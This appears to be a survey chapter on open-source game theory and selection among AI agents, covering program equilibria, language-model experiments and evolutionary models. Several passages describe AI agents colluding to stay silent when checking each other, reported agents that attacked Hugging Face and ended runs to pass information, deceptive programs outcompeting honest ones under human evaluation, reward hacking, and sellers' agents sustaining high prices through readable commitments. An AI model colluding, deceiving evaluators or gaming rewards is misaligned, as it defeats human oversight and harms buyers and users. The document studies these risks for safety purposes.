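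Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma, which others call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program against it earns at most 1 because CliqueBot defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

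CliqueBot resembles the clannish agent, which cooperates only with its own kind, but mimics can't exploit CliqueBot because a program that copies its entire text also copies its behaviour. This protection depends on the rules of the game, which guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that runs. Outside the model, someone has to check that. Otherwise, a player could show one program and run another, like the owner who shows a rival one contract and secretly gives the manager different instructions.

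CliqueBot is also brittle, since it defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a less brittle program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It can cooperate with programs written differently from itself, and a defector can't exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

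When two DupocBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They nevertheless cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, for the following reason:

1. Let X be the statement that both cooperate.
2. If X has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so X is true.
3. The programs can prove step 2 just by examining their own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X.
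5. Both programs therefore find a proof of X and cooperate.

However, seeing a program in full doesn't make its behaviour obvious. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives examples of programs that cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and of others that do the reverse.

### Running the other program

A program can also predict what another will do by running it. If both programs always did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper et al., 2024) examines a solution in which a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result.

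When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations stops as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating. Each program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. A program that always defects earns 5 in the 5% of cases where its opponent cooperates without simulating, and 1 otherwise. Its average of 1.2 is well below the 3 it could earn by cooperating.

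This works much like repeated play, with the simulated action in place of the other player's last move and ε in place of the chance that the game ends. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, that is more than one, and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared source of randomness, which can stop the simulations together.

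Proving what a language model with billions of weights will do is far beyond current techniques. Simulating one requires only a working copy, but few agents will give strangers their weights and prompt. A more practical option is for the model to write a short program that plays for it.

### Language models that read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. However, the question covers only one kind of partner, and a strategy that cooperates with unconditional cooperators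 could treat others very differently.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. They rewrote their programs before each of ten matches, after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were told to deceive where it helped.

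The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. After the first match, the programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code and more on what the opponent had done so far. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a ten-round game without anyone reading code, so the experiment doesn't show how much reading the code contributed to cooperation.

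Duclaux and colleagues study partial visibility. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be running, rather than the opponent's actual code. An agent might know, for example, only that its opponent belongs to the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information about the opponent made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

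They regard this as a danger, because developers sometimes use one agent to check another's work. Two agents that cooperate with each other would both keep quiet, even if each were tempted to report the other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Developers who design such checks therefore have reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other, while giving human overseers as much access as possible.

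## Models of selection among AI agents with readable values

Programs that read each other can cooperate where payoff maximisers would not. Whether such programs become common depends on what determines how many copies of each one run.

### What counts as fitness for an AI agent

Fitness depends on how agents are selected. If users switch to the agent that serves them best, fitness is user satisfaction. If operators run more copies of whichever agent earns most, it is profit. If developers retrain a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, it is the training score. These measures can favour different dispositions. For example, an agent that talks customers out of refunds might raise its operator's profit but lower the ratings users give it.

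Two groups may want to read an agent's values. Counterparts, the agents and people it deals with, use them to decide how to treat it. Selectors, such as users, operators and developers, use them to decide whether to run more copies. A disposition's commitment value comes from how counterparts respond to it. Selectors who can read an agent's values can also reward or penalise a disposition directly, regardless of the payoff it earns.

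In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI. Ao and Wu summarise one part of his argument as saying that an AI that can use its own discretion can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a strictly constrained AI would not. Competition might then gradually remove the constraints meant to prevent harm.

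In the trust game, an agent bound to reward trust does worse than an exploiter when types are hidden and trust is common, but better when types are visible. Hendrycks's claim therefore needs testing in cases where others can see the constraint.

### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu model a prisoner's dilemma in which people choose AI agents to act for them. They can choose a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which does what its user would want. Each person sees which AI the other uses but not what the other person prefers.

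Some people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get 3 extra units of utility from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by defecting on a cooperator. They want to cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate. So if fewer than half of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects without AI and earns 1.

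Suppose that is the case, and a conditional cooperator considers switching to the moral AI. The effect depends on whom they meet:

- A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI sees the constraint and cooperates, so both get 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5.
- A selfish person defects anyway, so the user gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1.
- Another user of the moral AI makes no difference, because the two would have cooperated in any case.

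If x is the share of conditional cooperators and nobody has switched yet, the average gain from switching is 5x − (1 − x), which is positive when x is above 1/6. As more people switch, fewer unconstrained cooperators are left to win over, and the gain shrinks to zero. When x is 0.4, the gain reaches zero once 70% of conditional cooperators have switched. Selfish people never switch, because they would lose the option to defect.

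| At x = 0.4 | Share of population | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 28% | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI | 12% | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 60% | 2.12 |

The moral AI has helped everyone, since they all earn more than 1. But it has helped selfish people most, because they defect on every moral AI they meet. Conditional cooperators earn 1.31 on average. Those who switched earn less than those who didn't, but they are just as satisfied, because they enjoy mutual cooperation more often.

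In this model, selection acts on human preferences, not on the AIs. Selfish people earn more, so selfishness spreads. As the share of conditional cooperators falls, so does demand for the moral AI. Both stop falling when the share reaches 1/6, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone earns 1 again. By then, a population that started with a share of 0.4 has lost more than half its conditional cooperators. Without the moral AI, it would have kept them all, because everyone would have defected and earned the same.

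Ao and Wu call the moral AI self-liquidating. It disappears, as Hendrycks's argument would suggest, but for almost the opposite reason. People want this AI because of its constraint, but the cooperation it brings about enriches the people who have no use for it.

How long this takes depends on how fast human preferences change, and they could change much more slowly than AI products do. Selection on the AIs themselves could work faster. If operators copied the AIs that earned the most, the moral AI would lose immediately, since it earns 1.20 in the example while unconstrained AIs average 2.03.

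Its weakness is that it cooperates with everyone. An AI bound to cooperate only with others under the same constraint would earn 3 with its own kind and 1 with defectors. It could therefore spread among defectors, as clannish agents do, if others could verify the constraint.

### Hidden constraints, leaks and refusals

Ao and Wu change three of their assumptions in turn. In the first variation, each side sees the other's AI only with probability p. The moral AI cooperates whether or not the other side sees its constraint, but it wins cooperation only when the other side sees it. People then stop using the moral AI at a share of 1/(6p), or one third if p is one half. Lower visibility makes the moral AI less useful but leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. With these payoffs, the formula applies when p is above 1/3. For lower values, Ao and Wu show only that selfish people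 do at least as well as conditional cooperators.

In the second variation, the constraint sometimes fails, and the user can then choose freely without the other side noticing. If this happens with a small probability ε, others still respond to the constraint as before. But a user who escapes it can defect on unconstrained AIs and so avoid exploitation by selfish people. The moral AI becomes slightly more attractive to conditional cooperators, who go on using it until their share falls to

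(1 − ε)/(6 − 2ε)

If the constraint fails one time in ten, this figure falls from 16.7% to about 15.5%. So an imperfect safeguard keeps the moral AI in use for longer, and selection against conditional cooperators goes further.

The third variation lets people refuse to deal with someone after seeing their AI. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people use it, because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Selection stops because everyone earns the same payoff of 3.

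Other equilibria still favour selfish people. Suppose that both sides get 0.5 after a refusal and that a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators might all use the moral AI and refuse to deal with selfish people, who use unconstrained AIs. Conditional cooperators then average 0.75, while selfish people, who still deal with one another, average 0.95. The conditional cooperators' share therefore falls, even though the basic model has no selection against them when their share is below 1/6. A right to refuse is thus not enough by itself. A platform that admitted only moral AIs could bring about the better equilibrium directly.

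### Machines that build machines

Unlike the AIs in Ao and Wu's model, which don't reproduce, the machines in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) build new machines and install their own software on them. The software specifies how many copies a machine makes before it starts producing goods for people. Firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity each one gets, but nobody can edit the software.

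For example, suppose that H million machines share a fixed supply of electricity and produce 4H/(H + 1) million units of output each round. Each unit is either a new machine or a consumer good, and machines wear out after one round. People do best with 1 million machines, which produce 2 million units. Half of these replace the machines and half go to consumers. Beyond 1 million, each extra machine would add less than one unit of output but take one unit to replace.

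If a copying error creates a few machines that each make slightly more than one copy, what happens to them depends on what buyers know about the software.

If buyers can identify faulty machines perfectly, the price of those machines can fall to zero. A firm would then lose money by giving a faulty machine enough electricity to make more than one copy, so faulty machines can't multiply. This also depends on the right prices. If all machines sold for the same price as consumer goods, firms wouldn't care which they produced, and faulty machines would spread even though everyone could identify them.

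If buyers know nothing about the software, they give every machine the same electricity, and the faulty machines outgrow the others.

Ely and Szentes focus mainly on the case between these two, in which buyers see how many copies a machine's maker produced, with a random error of at most a. A good machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + a could come from a good machine, and buyers treat all such readings alike. They can catch a faulty machine only if the reading exceeds 1 + a.

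Suppose a is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards the limit. Buyers catch a machine that makes 1% too many copies only once in 200 times. Even if they scrap all its copies whenever they catch it, its line grows by about 0.5% per generation. A machine with half the excess would gain half as much from copying, but buyers would catch it only a quarter as often. So some excess is small enough to spread, however accurate the readings are.

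With any such imperfection, the only stable market is one in which machines produce nothing but machines. In the example, the market then has 3 million machines, each with just enough electricity to replace itself. Output has risen from 2 million to 3 million units, but people get none of it. No other kind of machine can invade, because none could copy itself faster than one that puts everything into copying.

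The result depends on large errors being very rare, which follows from Ely and Szentes's assumption that the probability density of errors is continuous. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a machine with a 1% excess 5% of the time and could contain it by scrapping its copies.

Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. They could detect even a small excess by pooling readings from a whole line of machines, and they would have time to do so, since a line that grows by 0.5% per generation takes about 140 generations to double. Ely and Szentes give a good reason not to rely on market prices alone, but we can learn little from their result about how quickly things would go wrong or what people could do in the meantime.

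### Systems that design their successors

An AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything at once, whereas copying errors are usually small. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give it.

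A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line is 3 times its original size and the second is 1,024 times its original size.

Average fitness can fall over time, because nothing guarantees that a program designs good successors. Harris shows that this does not happen if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program can reach, because the locked copies preserve each improvement.

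Traits that increase fitness may still be bad for people. Harris considers the case where people allocate computing power by their own judgement, so a program gains both from real capability and from deceiving its evaluators. If these gains add up and programs inherit the two traits independently, selection raises both traits to their maximum. Even a small advantage from deception has a large effect over time. If evaluators give 10 units of computing power to an honest program and 11 to an equally capable deceptive one, the deceptive line will be about 117 times as large as the honest one after 50 generations of exact copying.

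Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. A program would then gain nothing by deceiving people, although it could still gain by exploiting flaws in the task (reward hacking). If the task is to make money in a market, an objective measure of profit will also reward profits made at other people's expense.

Harris assumes that deception doesn't reduce capability. If skill at deceiving reduced fitness enough, deceivers might not spread, as in Heller and Mohlin's model. The programs also don't interact, so none can gain from a disposition that others respond to. The model therefore shows what happens when selectors misread an agent, but not how counterparts would affect the result.

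### Predictions for agents that deal with each other

The results from earlier sections suggest that when agents do interact and operators copy those that earn most, which values survive depends on how well counterparts can read each other and on the index of assortativity σ. If an operator has a new agent do 30% of its business with copies of itself, σ is about 0.3, however rare that agent is in the market. In an open market where agents meet at random, σ is close to zero.

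| Can counterparts read values? | Random meetings (σ = 0) | Copies often meet (σ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Agents act as if they maximised their own payoff, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma | Agents act like homo moralis with κ = σ, so some cooperation appears in the prisoner's dilemma once σ is above 1/4 |
| Sometimes | Agents that recognise each other can displace an inefficient outcome, but slowly at first | The same agents spread quickly, even from very small numbers |
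| Always | Outcomes are efficient if agents care only about outcomes; many others can last if agents discriminate by type | Discriminating agents can still sustain many outcomes, but cooperative newcomers find it easier to get started |

The difference in the middle row can be large. Suppose everyone defects, and a new agent cooperates only when it recognises a copy of itself, which it does one time in ten. Two copies that meet then earn 0.29 more than defectors. If copies make up 1% of the market and agents meet at random, the copies' average advantage is only 0.0029 per meeting, and a small loss of payoff from checking would cancel it. If σ is 0.3, the advantage is about 0.087, thirty times as much.

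Assortment also makes mistakes less damaging. In the coordination game without assortment, agents that mistook one resident in a hundred for a copy of themselves could spread only if they made up at least one in 200 of the population. If σ is above about 0.005, they can spread however few they are. Operators who run many copies of an agent side by side therefore make it easier for the copies to start cooperating, whether or not the operators want them to.

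The bottom row applies when very different agents can appear. If developers only adjust how much weight an agent puts on its counterpart's payoff, selection should produce altruism when efforts are complements and, under random matching, spite when they are substitutes. But a new prompt can change an agent's behaviour completely in one step, so the models that allow a wide range of types seem the better guide for AI agents.

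Hendrycks's claim fits best when values are hidden and agents meet at random. In the other cases payoff maximisers may lose, but the agents that replace them may be no better for people, since they could be spiteful or loyal only to their own kind.

### Training a model to be homo moralis

Developers can also try to choose an agent's preferences instead of leaving them to selection. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to turn OpenAI's GPT-4o into two of the theory's types. They worked out what a payoff maximiser and a homo moralis with a κ of 1/2 would do in versions of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. For each type, they trained a separate copy of the model on 400 worked examples.

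They tested the models in this prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs for each and 50 sessions. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma results and a κ estimated from all three games. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger with 112 participants.

| | Cooperates as first mover | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Estimated κ |
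|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% | 0.05 |
| Trained as payoff maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Trained as homo moralis | 98% | 89% | 6% | 0.41 |

The model trained as homo moralis came fairly close to its target overall. With a κ of 1/2, it should return cooperation in four of the six versions, and it nearly always did. In the other two, exploiting a cooperator earned 90 points and left the other player with 10, so two agents who each cooperated when moving first and exploited when moving second would average 50.

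In one of these versions, mutual cooperation earned 45, so homo moralis has no moral reason to return cooperation, and the model did so 32% of the time. In the other, mutual cooperation earned 55, and the model always returned cooperation. It did so even though the moral gain of 5 is too small to outweigh the selfish gain from exploiting cooperators, which averages about 16 given how often the model expected others to cooperate first.

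The model trained as a payoff maximiser fit that description less well, and anyone who relied on the developer's account of it would have misjudged it. It always cooperated as first mover, although by its own stated expectations defecting would earn more. In the version where mutual cooperation earned 45 points, those expectations implied an average of 27.5 points from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. In the trust game it returned the money 55% of the time, although keeping it always earned more. In the ultimatum game it never accepted the lowest offer, 15 points, although rejecting it left the model with only 10.

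Lu and colleagues also tried describing the two preferences in the prompt instead of training the model, but this didn't produce consistent types. Abels and colleagues, using other models and games, found that instructions strongly affected how agents played. How easily developers can install a preference may therefore differ between models.

### Efficient for the sellers

An efficient outcome is best for the players but may be bad for everyone else. In Lu and colleagues' last experiment, for example, two models each ran a firm and set prices for 300 rounds, selling similar products that cost 1 to make. Payoff maximisers who met only once would each charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93, which is the efficient price because only the sellers are players.

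Homo moralis should charge more than a payoff maximiser, because it considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price. With the demand function that Lu and colleagues used, the condition for its price is

4 × (price − 1) × [1 − (1 + κ) × market share] = 1

The table gives the solutions for three degrees of morality. Market share here means the share of all potential buyers who buy from that firm. Buyers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay, calculated with the standard formula for this kind of demand.

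| Sellers | Price | Joint profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximisers (κ = 0) | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 |
| Homo moralis (κ = 1/2) | 1.71 | 61.4 | 49.9 |
| *Homo kantiensis* (κ = 1) | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 |

Two perfectly moral sellers would charge the monopoly price. They would earn 22.9 more than payoff maximisers, and buyers would lose 38.8. Homo moralis considers what would happen if its rival did the same, but not how buyers would be affected.

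The trained models didn't behave like this. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all pairs charged more than 1.47, but the pair trained as homo moralis charged the least and the untrained pair the most. When told that undercutting a rival brings more sales, the homo moralis pair often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues conclude that moral preferences may make pricing more competitive. But the utility function used in training implies higher prices, so the training may not have carried over from the prisoner's dilemma to pricing, or the model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes buyers. Each pair also had only three runs per prompt, and repeated pricing can have many equilibria.

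Readable values give sellers another way to keep prices high. If two sellers both charge 1.93, each earns about 34, but either could earn about 41 by undercutting the other at 1.66. Suppose, however, that each can read the other's plan before setting its price, and charges 1.93 only if the other is bound to do the same. A seller that planned to undercut would then face a competitor charging about 1.47 and earn only about 22. The high price can therefore last even if the sellers meet just once and exchange no messages.

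Buyers have better prospects if their own agents can bargain with the sellers. High prices reduce the total gain to buyers and sellers from 116 to 100, so some deal would leave both sides better off. In Tu and Juang's model with several populations and visible types, an outcome that wastes such a gain can't be stable. But the model doesn't determine how the two sides would divide the gain, and buyers might get very little.
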